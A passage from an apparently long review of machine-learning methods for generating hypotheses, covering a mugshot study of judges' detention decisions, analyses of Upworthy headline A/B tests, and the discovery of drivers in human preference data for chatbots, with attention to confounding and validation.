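|---|---|---|
| People naming differences | Generated faces and feedback on the network's predictions | Real defendants' faces and judges' decisions |
| Assistants sorting the descriptions | What the namers wrote | The study's findings |
| People rating mugshots | Real mugshots and a scale for one quality | Judges' decisions |
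| The researchers | The training cases and the 9,604 main cases | The 19,009 untouched cases, until acceptance |

The namers never saw a real outcome, but they were only partly blind, because they knew the task was about detention and learned from the feedback which faces the network rated as risky. Someone who already believed that judges dislike scruffy defendants might notice a beard before a jawline. The ratings of real mugshots provide a check, because a feature the namers had only imagined should not have predicted anything.

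The raters could introduce their own bias. They may have scored a face as less well-groomed if it looked threatening for some other reason, even without knowing what the judge decided.

### Testing whether the features were already known

Psychologists have studied faces in court for decades. Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues note in *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime* that more attractive defendants often seem less guilty and receive lighter sentences. A network trained on mugshots might have picked up only effects like these, which were already known.

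Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore had people rate the mugshots for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and controlled for these ratings along with age, gender, race and skin tone. They also controlled for laypeople's guesses about whom a judge would detain. These guesses were meant to cover whatever people believe about faces and detention, including beliefs they cannot put into words. With these controls, the relationship between the network's prediction and the judges' decisions weakened only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62, so the prediction reflected something that the controls did not capture.

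The link with detention was more robust for heaviness than for grooming. After controlling for the other feature and all the same factors, the drop in detention per point of heaviness hardly changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The drop per point of grooming halved, from 2.0 to 1.0, and was no longer significant at the 5% level. This may be because judges respond to an impression of competence that tends to accompany good grooming. Alternatively, grooming may create that impression, in which case controlling for competence hides part of grooming's real influence. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

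Laypeople's 51.4% accuracy on real mugshots is only weak evidence that the features were unknown. Grooming alone has an AUC of 0.531, so someone who always chose the face with the lower average grooming rating would be right only about 53% of the time. Laypeople could have scored this low even if they already believed that grooming mattered.

The team also recruited 15 people who worked at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges make these decisions, they talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law. The only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. They then looked at pairs of real mugshots and made 360 forecasts. Their forecasts and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions about these defendants. Together they explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum, which suggests that the practitioners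 and the network relied on different information.

This test is clever because it can detect knowledge that practitioners use but can't state. However, it is small, and all the participants worked on the defence side. After seeing the mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, so the evidence that the idea was new is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming.

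Novelty doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true, since a surprising feature can correlate with judges' decisions without influencing them, just as easily as an obvious one.

### Why morphing is not an experiment on judges

Morphing a face shows how the change affects the network's prediction. The network was trained on past cases, so it will use any visible feature that correlated with detention, whether or not judges reacted to it. If judges detained people because of something they heard in court, and those people also tended to look scruffy in their mugshots, making a face scruffier would still raise the predicted risk of detention.

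The two faces in a morphed pair differ in whatever moves the prediction, which may be several features at once, and no judge saw either face. The pair is therefore not a counterfactual pair either. Some later descriptions miss this. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025), for example, says that Ludwig and Mullainathan altered facial features to explore how the alterations "affect judicial decisions".

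The team ran one experiment, with laypeople rather than judges. They morphed generated faces to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy, and attached randomly chosen charges and criminal records. Participants playing the judge chose which of two defendants to detain, and they more often chose the less well-groomed or thinner-faced one. The effect was about as large as moving a defendant up the ranking of predicted rearrest risk by 4 percentile points for grooming and 6 for heaviness.

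The experimenters assigned the appearances at random, so nothing said in court could explain the result. The result makes it more plausible that appearance influences judges, but an online participant with a photograph and a short record has much less information than a judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that changing grooming in a generated face may also change other aspects of its appearance. Later researchers have run experiments of this kind on the people whose judgments they want to explain.

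### What else could explain the pattern

Judges might use appearance as a sign of risk, which they are legally supposed to assess. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimate how strong that sign would have to be. The detention rate rose by 0.70 for each unit of the network's prediction and by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk. For risk to be the whole explanation, each unit of the network's prediction would have to correspond to 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, units of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to only 0.61 units.

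Nobody can observe how many of the detained defendants would have reoffended, but to make up the difference, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network found errors by judges rather than a well-understood sign of risk. Their argument covers only rearrest, because their data had no usable record of missed court dates, so judges may have been responding to the risk of flight.

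The team's definition of detention suggests a more mundane explanation. According to the working paper, they counted defendants as released only if they left jail within three days of arrest. The detained group therefore includes people who were granted bail but couldn't pay it. People with little money may also look less well-groomed in a mugshot, so grooming could predict detention even if no judge noticed it.

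The team controlled for socioeconomic status, and both features still predicted detention. But they measured status by asking strangers to judge it from the same mugshots, which is a poor substitute for knowing whether someone can afford bail. They measured mental health the same way. For drug problems, they used whether the arrest was for a drug offence, which misses people with an addiction who were arrested for theft. Addiction could make a face thinner and also come up in court, so it might explain some of the result for heavy faces.

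Other differences are visible in the photographs. Most defendants wore their own clothes, but some appear to be in jail jumpsuits, perhaps because they were already in custody for something else. That could affect both a judge's decision and a rater's impression of grooming. *Facial Profiling*, a study of booking photos and sentencing for more than 1,100 people convicted of felonies, found that scars and visible tattoos made defendants look more threatening. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe no controls for either.

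Judges also have information that no photograph contains. They may read the police report and hear from prosecutors, defence lawyers and sometimes relatives. A defendant whose family comes to court might be both better groomed and more likely to be released. Controlling for ratings of the face cannot remove this confounder.

### Generating hypotheses as separate work

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing causes is beyond the scope of their article. They argue that generating hypotheses and testing them require different methods. An experimenter isolates one factor chosen in advance, while someone looking for ideas should search as much varied data as possible. They ask only that a new hypothesis be understandable, testable and correlated with the outcome. They argue that even a spurious correlation can be useful, because researchers learn from finding out what produced it.

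This defence is reasonable because researchers already choose which ideas to test through some mixture of observation, brainstorming and informal data analysis, and the evidence for these two features is at least as good as what those methods provide. But the article's language is sometimes stronger than its evidence. Its abstract says the face "matters greatly for the judge's jailing decision", which sounds like a causal claim, but the study shows only that the face helps predict the decision.

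Ludwig and Mullainathan also suggest how to test the hypotheses properly. In Chicago, defendants appear in court on a screen, and researchers could vary its size or distance from the judge to make appearance more or less visible. They could also help randomly chosen defendants tidy up before their hearings, which would change their grooming without changing their income or criminal record. The effect of a heavy face is harder to test in a real court. Researchers could alter the video of a defendant, but Ludwig and Mullainathan expect this to be a legal grey area.

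No one appears to have published such a trial or an independent replication in another county, although the data are public. Liang treats the study as part of a proof of concept that machine learning can guide researchers to simple, portable models. The study shows that people can extract a nameable feature from a network that nobody can read directly. But all the evidence about real judges comes from one county, so it is unknown whether these two features are portable.

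## Which headlines get clicked

Well-groomed defendants in Mecklenburg County may also have differed from the others in income or family support. A publisher can avoid this kind of problem by assigning headlines to readers at random. From January 2013 to April 2015, the American website Upworthy ran tens of thousands of A/B tests, in which it showed randomly chosen visitors different versions of the same thing and compared their responses. The results are public, and researchers have tried several ways of generating hypotheses from them.

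### What the headline tests hold constant

The Upworthy Research Archive covers 32,487 tests. In each test, visitors saw one of several "packages" (a headline and an image) for the same article. The archive records how many people saw each package and how many clicked, but nothing about individual visitors.

All the headlines in a test promote the same article, and each reader is shown one at random. A headline's win therefore can't be explained by a more interesting article or, except by chance, by differences between readers.

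However, Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not features of headlines. *Asking Questions with the Upworthy Archive*, a set of slides for a university course, gives an example with four headlines, including "Remember When Math Was 'Too Hard' For The Ladies? Not So Much." and one that begins "Feminism 101: This Girl Is Going Places". The first asks a question and alludes to a stereotype about maths, while the second announces a political theme and focuses on one girl. If the first got more clicks, any of these differences could be the reason. The slides also point out that the images shown with the headlines can differ, so the wording may not have affected the clicks at all.

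Combining many tests averages out the quirks of individual headlines, but not the differences that regularly accompany a feature. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Because visitors were randomly assigned to headlines, the average difference in clicks is a causal effect, but it is the effect of the whole headline, not just of asking a question. If Upworthy's writers tended to reveal less of the story when they asked a question, the average includes the effect of revealing less. The two headlines in a test are therefore not a counterfactual pair, which would differ only in whether the headline is a question.

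The statistical test also has to allow for these other differences. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) considers whether including a digit in a headline attracts clicks. Six headlines for the same article may have six different click rates even if digits make no systematic difference. With enough viewers, a naive test comparing a headline with a digit to one without will nearly always show a significant difference, which a researcher could mistakenly attribute to the digit.

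The randomisation probably failed between June 2013 and January 2014, and the problem may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, suspects that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic, showed everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. Headlines in the same test would then have had different audiences at different times. Teams that had already published causal findings repeated their analyses without these tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

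### Two ways to search for hypotheses

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from a task description and labelled examples, such as pairs of headlines marked with which got more clicks. HypoGeniC then scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts further examples, with a bonus for hypotheses that have been tested less. It also shows the model the examples that were predicted wrongly and prompts it for new hypotheses.

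This is close to how a person might work through the data, but a prompt has room for only a few examples at a time, and scoring hypotheses on every example is slow and expensive. The model is also told which headline won before it proposes a reason, which makes post-hoc rationalisation easy.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that uses a language model only after the search is over. It first converts each headline into a list of 1,536 numbers. Two sparse autoencoders re-express this list as 288 features, of which at most 12 are active for any one headline. The autoencoders learn these features from the headlines alone, without click data.

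The next step is to find the features that predict clicks. For each pair of headlines, the program subtracts one headline's feature values from the other's, and a regression uses the differences to predict the winner. Write *β* for the weights on the features. The regression minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so weak predictors drop out. Movva and colleagues adjust *λ* until exactly 20 features remain.

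A language model, GPT-4o, puts the features into words only at this point. For each feature, it reads ten headlines with high values and ten with low values and describes what distinguishes them, repeating this three times. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks 200 headlines for each description, and the program keeps the description that best matches the feature. Because GPT-4o compares headlines by feature value rather than by whether they won, it has less opportunity than HypoGeniC's model to invent a reason for a known result, though it can still misdescribe the feature.

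### How much a description can lose

Movva and colleagues measure the strength of a feature or a description with what they call the separation score, *S*. This is the difference in average outcomes between texts with and without it, ignoring the sign. They choose features for their ability to predict, but a researcher will test and use the descriptions. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much weaker a description can be than its feature. For any outcome between 0 and 1,

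$$S(\text{description})\ge S(\text{feature})-\delta,$$

$$\delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{description absent}],\Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}.$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description. A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

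Suppose precision is 0.9, recall is 0.8, and the feature is inactive in 95% of texts. The description then fits about 4.4% of texts, so it is absent from about 95.6%, and the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.95. This gives

$$\delta=\frac{1-0.8}{0.95}\approx 0.21.$$

If the feature has a separation score of 0.26, the description is guaranteed a score of only 0.05. If the feature's score is below 0.21, there is no guarantee. The real loss will often be much smaller, because the bound also covers cases where the description misses exactly the texts that made the feature predictive.

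The bound is a good reason to look for accurate descriptions, and an experiment on Yelp restaurant reviews confirms that they help. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features, then compared the ones that matched the feature best and worst. The best match predicted ratings better than the worst for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best match was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was about restaurants responding to a problem or complaint, and it explained 0.3%.

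With headlines, though, the largest loss came before any language model was involved. Predictions from the 288 features had an AUC about 0.08 lower than predictions from the original 1,536 numbers. The features therefore lacked some of what attracts clicks, and no description of them could recover it.

### Fifteen hypotheses that passed

After removing tests from the period with faulty randomisation, Movva and colleagues had 14,128 tests with at least two headlines. They took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test and used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for adjusting settings and 4,400 as held-out data. Upworthy sometimes reused headlines, so they ensured that none appeared in both the training and held-out data.

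They compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC and two other methods. NLParam trains a network to predict the winning headline through a small number of units, then uses a language model to label those units. BERTopic groups texts by topic and labels the groups. Each method produced 20 hypotheses, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out headlines fit each one. They then ran one regression per method on all 20 of its hypotheses and counted those that were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

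| Method | Significant hypotheses (of 20) | AUC of all 20 together |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.693 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.660 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.646 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.619 |

HypotheSAEs is clearly ahead in the number of significant hypotheses, but its lead in AUC is modest. The regression tests whether each hypothesis adds anything to the other 19, so a true hypothesis can fail because another is nearly the same. Two of HypoGeniC's three significant hypotheses overlap, since both mention curiosity. The count therefore measures how many distinct patterns a method finds, not what share of its hypotheses are true. HypoGeniC also used a weaker model, its default GPT-4o-mini, to propose hypotheses.

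Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, got a different ranking on a headline benchmark with fewer than 1,000 examples. Predictions based on HypoGeniC's hypotheses were right 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those of HypotheSAEs. The small dataset may have put HypotheSAEs at a disadvantage, because a sparse autoencoder needs a lot of text to learn useful features. GPT-4o did better than both, at 68.2%, when it reasoned about the headlines without any examples or generated hypotheses. A set of hypotheses can therefore pass a test of prediction and still be less useful than what the model could already do without them.

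Upworthy's results and several studies of them have been online for years, so some of that ability may come from the model's training data. A hypothesis recalled from those studies would still be correct. But *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, argues that success through recall would not show that the model can generate good hypotheses about new material.

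No method could have predicted every winner, because some headlines won by chance. In the two-headline tests that *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* analyses, the median headline had 3,178 views. With that many views, a headline that 1% of readers would click on is expected to get about 32 clicks, and one that 1.1% would click on about 35. The better headline would get fewer clicks by chance in about a third of such tests.

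### Large effects and poor predictions

The table below gives nine of the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. A positive score means that the feature is associated with winning.

| The headline ... | Separation score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mentions photography or images | +0.26 | 0.51 |
| mentions something uncomfortable or embarrassing | +0.16 | 0.58 |
| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | 0.56 |
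| focuses on a woman and her personal journey | +0.14 | 0.52 |
| emphasises a video | +0.13 | 0.53 |
| asks the reader a question | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| addresses collective responsibility or action | −0.13 | 0.56 |
| mentions environmental issues | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| mentions actions that help a community | −0.16 | 0.53 |

Photography has the largest separation score but almost the lowest AUC, which can happen when a feature is rare. For example, out of 1,000 pairs of headlines, there might be only 20 in which exactly one headline mentions photography. If that headline wins 15 of the 20, its success rate is 75%, which is a large effect. But in the other 980 pairs, photography gives no reason to choose either headline, so guessing would get about 490 right. The total is about 505 out of 1,000, for an AUC of about 0.51.

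A writer can use the separation score to see how much better headlines with the feature did, whereas AUC shows a forecaster how much the feature helps prediction across all headlines. A researcher who ranked hypotheses by AUC would discard the one about photography, even though it might be worth testing.

Both numbers are based only on which headline in each pair got more clicks. A headline with a few more clicks counts the same as one with twice as many, so neither number measures the size of an effect on clicks. Movva and colleagues also chose the most and least successful headlines from each test, so the scores don't describe a typical pair.

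Language models did all the marking, with no human check. GPT-4o-mini marked both the headlines used to choose descriptions and the held-out headlines, so any quirk in how it marked "surprise", for example, would affect both steps. The scores could well drop if people marked the headlines, as people did in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

A more basic problem is that several of the features may reflect another feature that no hypothesis describes. Politics, the environment, collective responsibility and helping a community are all associated with fewer clicks. Readers may dislike each of these subjects. Or these headlines may reveal that the article is worthy and earnest, while the competing headline for the same article does not. Clicks would then depend on how much the headline gives away, and the subjects would only be correlated with that. The regression controls for the other 19 hypotheses,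 but not for how much a headline gives away, because none of the hypotheses proposed it.

HypotheSAEs, NLParam and HypoGeniC all found that question headlines get fewer clicks, with scores of −0.12, −0.12 and −0.11. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from an error in one method. But all three used the same tests, so if questions on Upworthy usually came with something else that put readers off, all three would have made the same mistake. Settling whether the question form itself puts readers off would take new tests in which a writer turns a statement into a question and changes as little else as possible.

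### Testing hypotheses on other data

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) also generated hypotheses from Upworthy's headlines, by combining language models, machine learning and psychology experiments. They tested some of the hypotheses on two other datasets, one with 1,600 A/B tests and one with over 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour decreased it.

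A third hypothesis was that mentioning multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, would affect engagement. Such mentions significantly increased engagement in one dataset and significantly decreased it in the other. The decrease was probably in the social media dataset, since HypotheSAEs found positive scores for both photography and video on Upworthy.

This failure is useful because if Batista and Ross had tested the hypothesis only on more headlines from the same website, they might have recommended mentioning videos everywhere. Their result is compatible with the definition of a driver, since changing a feature can raise the chance of a click in one setting and lower it in another. A promise of a video may attract someone browsing a website but add nothing for someone who can already see the video in a post. A hypothesis should therefore specify where it applies.

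The change of sign may also come partly from the loss of randomisation rather than a difference between the audiences. The A/B tests compared headlines for the same article, but the social media posts may have been about different things, and those that mentioned videos may have done badly because of their subjects.

Movva and colleagues compared their own hypotheses with five from Batista and Ross, which people had validated by marking headlines. The five had a joint AUC of 0.59 on the held-out headlines, and adding the 15 significant hypotheses from their method, HypotheSAEs, raised it to 0.70. All 15 remained significant, so they were not just restatements of the earlier five. The comparison slightly favours HypotheSAEs, however, because the team had picked the 15 for being significant on those same held-out headlines.

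The age of the data is another limit. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA-Time* that a randomised trial measures an effect in one population at one time. They use Upworthy's tests to study how to estimate a treatment's effect at a different time, which requires assumptions about how effects change. Upworthy's visitors clicked more than a decade ago, and readers who have since seen many headlines about shocked people may no longer respond to such headlines.

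### Starting from theory

Researchers can also begin with existing theories and use the headlines only to test them. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) drew on psychology, other research and industry advice to list features that might affect clicks. They measured these features with text-analysis software, used human judges to check that the software measured what it was meant to, and tested which features affected clicks.

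The features mattered overall, but earlier research and industry advice were not always a good guide to whether they would help or hurt. The theories can support opposite predictions. In a 2021 draft, Banerjee and Urminsky describe evidence that people prefer text that is easy to process, but also that difficult text can make them engage more. Leaving out information may arouse curiosity, or may make a headline less credible.

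Such theories can sensibly explain either result, so a hypothesis that fits a known theory may still have the direction wrong. Findings from the theory-led approach are easier to interpret, because the researchers choose the features before they see the results and don't have to work out what an unnamed feature means. But the approach can't find anything that no theory or adviser has suggested.

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) took the strongest precautions against chance findings. They formed hypotheses from earlier research and a small exploratory part of the archive, then published them as part of a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have the results. They tested the hypotheses only afterwards, on a much larger part of the data.

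The archive's creators released 4,873 tests for exploration and withheld another 22,743, which they shared only with researchers whose plans had passed peer review. This is a better safeguard than a promise not to look, because the researchers could not have adjusted their hypotheses to fit data they didn't have.

According to Matias, the registered report compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Words such as "I", "she" and "they" increased clicks, while "we" decreased them. Headlines that were longer or used negative emotion words also got more clicks. These results fit some of the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs well. That method found that headlines about individual women or men did better and headlines about collective responsibility did worse, and such headlines probably contain more of the same pronouns.

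The agreement makes it very likely that the pattern on Upworthy is real, but it also shows that many descriptions can fit the same pattern. Readers might respond to the word "she", to a story about one person, or to the absence of a moral appeal. Preregistering a hypothesis about pronouns prevents researchers from changing it to suit the data, but cannot establish that pronouns drive clicks. A writer could test that by replacing "she" with the woman's name and leaving the rest of the headline unchanged.

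### Writing new material from a hypothesis

Hypotheses about headlines are practical partly because people can use them to write new headlines. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) propose a framework in which language models generate and validate hypotheses, which then guide the training of a model that writes marketing content. The hypotheses act as constraints, like principles from a theory. The model is meant to learn principles that hold in different contexts, rather than imitate whatever happened to succeed in one dataset.

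Using a hypothesis to write new headlines makes sense if it identifies a real driver of clicks rather than a correlate. If surprise attracts clicks, a model that adds surprise should write headlines that get more of them. But if surprising headlines did well only because they hid the subject, the model could add "You'll be shocked" to a headline that still gives everything away, and it would get no more clicks. Showing the new headlines to randomly chosen readers would test whether following the hypothesis increases clicks. Testing whether surprise itself causes the increase would also require the model to keep everything else about the headlines the same.

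Sengupta and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with sign-up forms on a company's website. Their system had proposed that forms do better when they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. The company randomly split its traffic between its usual design and a new one based on this hypothesis. The old design got about 3,400 sign-ups and the new one about 15,100, an increase of 344%, which is far too large to be chance. But the hypothesis combined two changes, so the experiment supports the new design as a whole without showing whether the shadow had any effect. The company could find out by testing centred forms with and without the shadow.

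### When an effect reverses between groups

An effect can also change sign within a single dataset. HypotheSAEs produced an example when Movva and colleagues applied it to US Congress speeches from 2005 to 2007. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" had a separation score of 0.30 in favour of Republican speakers, the highest of any Republican feature on the list, and passed the test on held-out speeches.

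Sengupta and colleagues explain that this is misleading because most uses of the phrase come from the majority party, and 95% of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted the speaker's party. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. Testing on held-out speeches could not reveal the problem because they had the same imbalance as the training speeches.

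The ExperiGen system uses one language model to propose hypotheses and another to test them. It caught the mistake after the first test, when the proposing model suggested the session as a possible confounder and the testing model added it to the analysis.

Xu and colleagues, whose national parks example appeared earlier, build the comparison between groups into the search itself. They begin with the features from HypotheSAEs and have the researcher specify a covariate, which is another recorded property of each text, such as its date or subject. Write *z* for a feature and *c* for a covariate that is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Their interaction method predicts the outcome from

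$$\beta z+\alpha c+\gamma zc.$$

The effect of the feature is *β* in the first group and *β* + *γ* in the second. If *β* is 1 and *γ* is −2, the effects are 1 and −1. They cancel if the groups are the same size, like the effects of confidence in medical questions and jokes. The interaction method can still select the feature because *γ* is large in magnitude.

The team tested this by building two collections of congressional bills in which the differences in subject reversed after 2011. They scored how closely each method's hypotheses matched the planted differences, from 0 to 1, when a language model marked new texts. The ordinary selection method scored 0.36 and the interaction method 0.58. Adding the covariate to a language model's prompt instead scored 0.33.

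The interaction method is poor at finding another kind of pattern, differences within a rare group. To find these, Xu and colleagues subtract each group's average from its texts and give texts from rare groups more weight. When the relevant group was rarest, this method scored 0.53, compared with 0.23 for ordinary selection and 0.21 for the interaction method. But it did not help with reversals, because it assumes that an effect has the same direction in every group. Researchers therefore need some idea of which problem they have before they choose a method.

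On real data, Xu and colleagues used the second method, asking two political scholars to rate hypotheses about speeches and two education researchers to rate hypotheses about maths lessons. Hypotheses found only by the new method averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those found only by ordinary selection. These averages come from only a few hypotheses, and an expert can find a hypothesis helpful even if it is false.

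Researchers could apply the same approach to headlines, using the article's subject or the year of the test as the covariate. They might find, for example, that headlines phrased as questions put readers off political articles but attract them to health articles. They would have to suspect such a difference first, because these methods can't identify which covariates matter or correct for ones they leave out.

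## Which chatbot answers people prefer

Researchers who study chatbots have data much like the data from Upworthy's headline tests. Someone types a question, a website shows them answers from two language models, and they pick the better one. Both answers respond to the same question, as both headlines in a test promoted the same article.

Developers use people's choices between chatbot answers to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. They then train chatbots to write answers that the reward models score highly. Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena, ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. If people pick answers for sounding confident rather than for being accurate, developers may unknowingly train chatbots to sound confident.

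### Principles that reproduce the choices

In a training method called constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles, or constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start with the choices and search for the constitution *c* that best reproduces them:

$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(\text{people's choices},\ \text{model's choices given } c\big),$$

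where *c* may contain only a small number of principles.

A language model first reads each pair of answers and the choice made between them, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a model then marks which answer each principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that do not help reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by how many more choices they predict correctly than incorrectly.

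As with HypoGeniC, the model is shown which answer won before it proposes a reason, so the later testing and filtering matter a great deal. When Findeis and colleagues skipped those steps, agreement fell on every dataset they tried, and the constitutions did no better than guessing where the choices went against the answers the model tends to favor.

The team first tried the method on planted drivers, which are rules the experimenter builds into the data so that the right hypothesis is known. One set of 30 pairs followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the planted rules. But each pair illustrated one simple rule, which is rarely true of real choices.

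Language models often choose the same chatbot answers as people without being given any principles, so high agreement is weak evidence that the principles are good. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgments about chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues addressed this problem by reversing all the choices, so that a model relying on its usual preferences would usually be wrong. They generated constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one, so the principles did carry information about the choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, which shows that a hypothesis can fail this kind of test because the annotator can't apply it.

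The method also found principles that few people would admit to following. On Chatbot Arena, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57.1% of the choices to which it applied, and one favouring numbered lists matched 62.3%. Findeis and colleagues say these matches don't show that the principles caused people's choices. Several constitutions may reproduce the same choices equally well, and people may have used none of them.

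### Features that differ between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched for patterns first and used a language model only afterwards. Their method, WIMHF, is closely related to HypotheSAEs, which Movva also helped develop. They applied WIMHF to seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

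The program first converts each answer into 1,536 numbers and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then expresses this difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of something than answer B, and negative when it has less. HypotheSAEs learned its features from single headlines and subtracted them later, whereas WIMHF learns its features from the differences between two answers to the same question.

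A language model then reads five pairs with very high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes answer A. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a second model marks 300 held-out pairs, giving 1 if A fits the description better, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values measures fidelity. The program keeps the best of the five descriptions, and drops the feature if the correlation is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

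This check is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, which would account for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Many descriptions will correlate much more strongly, but passing the check shows only that a description is related to its feature. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise researchers to read pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a description.

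The last step relates each feature to the choices while controlling for length. Write *z* for the feature's value and *ℓ* for the difference in word count. The regression is

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell),$$

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. If *β* is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than their length would predict.

Movva and colleagues report that refusing the user's request changes the win rate on Chatbot Arena by −31 percentage points. This is answer A's win rate when A refuses more, minus its win rate when answer B refuses more. Since the order of the answers is random, a refusal wins about 34–35% of the time against an equally long answer that doesn't refuse, and loses about 65–66% of the time.

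### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps produce a list of the ways the paired answers differ, without using people's choices between them. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the ones that predict the choices. If both answers in every pair are secular, analyzing the choices can't reveal whether people would have preferred a religious answer.

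Two of the datasets show that conclusions about what people prefer can partly reflect how the answers were generated. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values. Those answers are similar in style but differ in subject; one might emphasise social justice and another practical advice. A researcher might therefore conclude from PRISM alone that people care about tone and refusals, or from Community Alignment alone that they care about themes.

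The discovered drivers are therefore limited to what varied in the data. Researchers can check what varied before they pay anyone to judge the answers, which is a practical advantage of separating the two kinds of preference.

### What three checks establish

Movva and colleagues validated their features in three ways. They first tested how well all 32 features together predict the choices. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the full text of the answers and a simpler model on the original 1,536 numbers. The table gives the AUC of all three, and the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

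| Dataset | 32 features | 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Results vary widely around this average. The features capture nearly everything the reward model can predict on Chatbot Arena but miss most of it on HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, so the list of features gives a very incomplete picture of the choices in that dataset.

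This test uses the numerical features, not their descriptions. It shows that the sparse autoencoder kept much of the information that predicts choices, but a feature can predict well and still have a misleading description.

The second check compares the descriptions with the reasons some contributors to Community Alignment wrote for preferring an answer. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the reason mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% for four randomly selected inactive features.

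This result is less informative about what drives people's choices than it first appears. The judging model was told to ignore direction, so a comment that someone loved the discussion of AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The active features are the ones on which the two answers differ most, regardless of how anyone voted. People explaining a choice tend to mention something that differs between the options, so they will mention active features more often than inactive ones, whether or not those features influenced them. The check is good evidence that the descriptions name differences people can see, so it validates the measurable preferences much better than the expressed ones.

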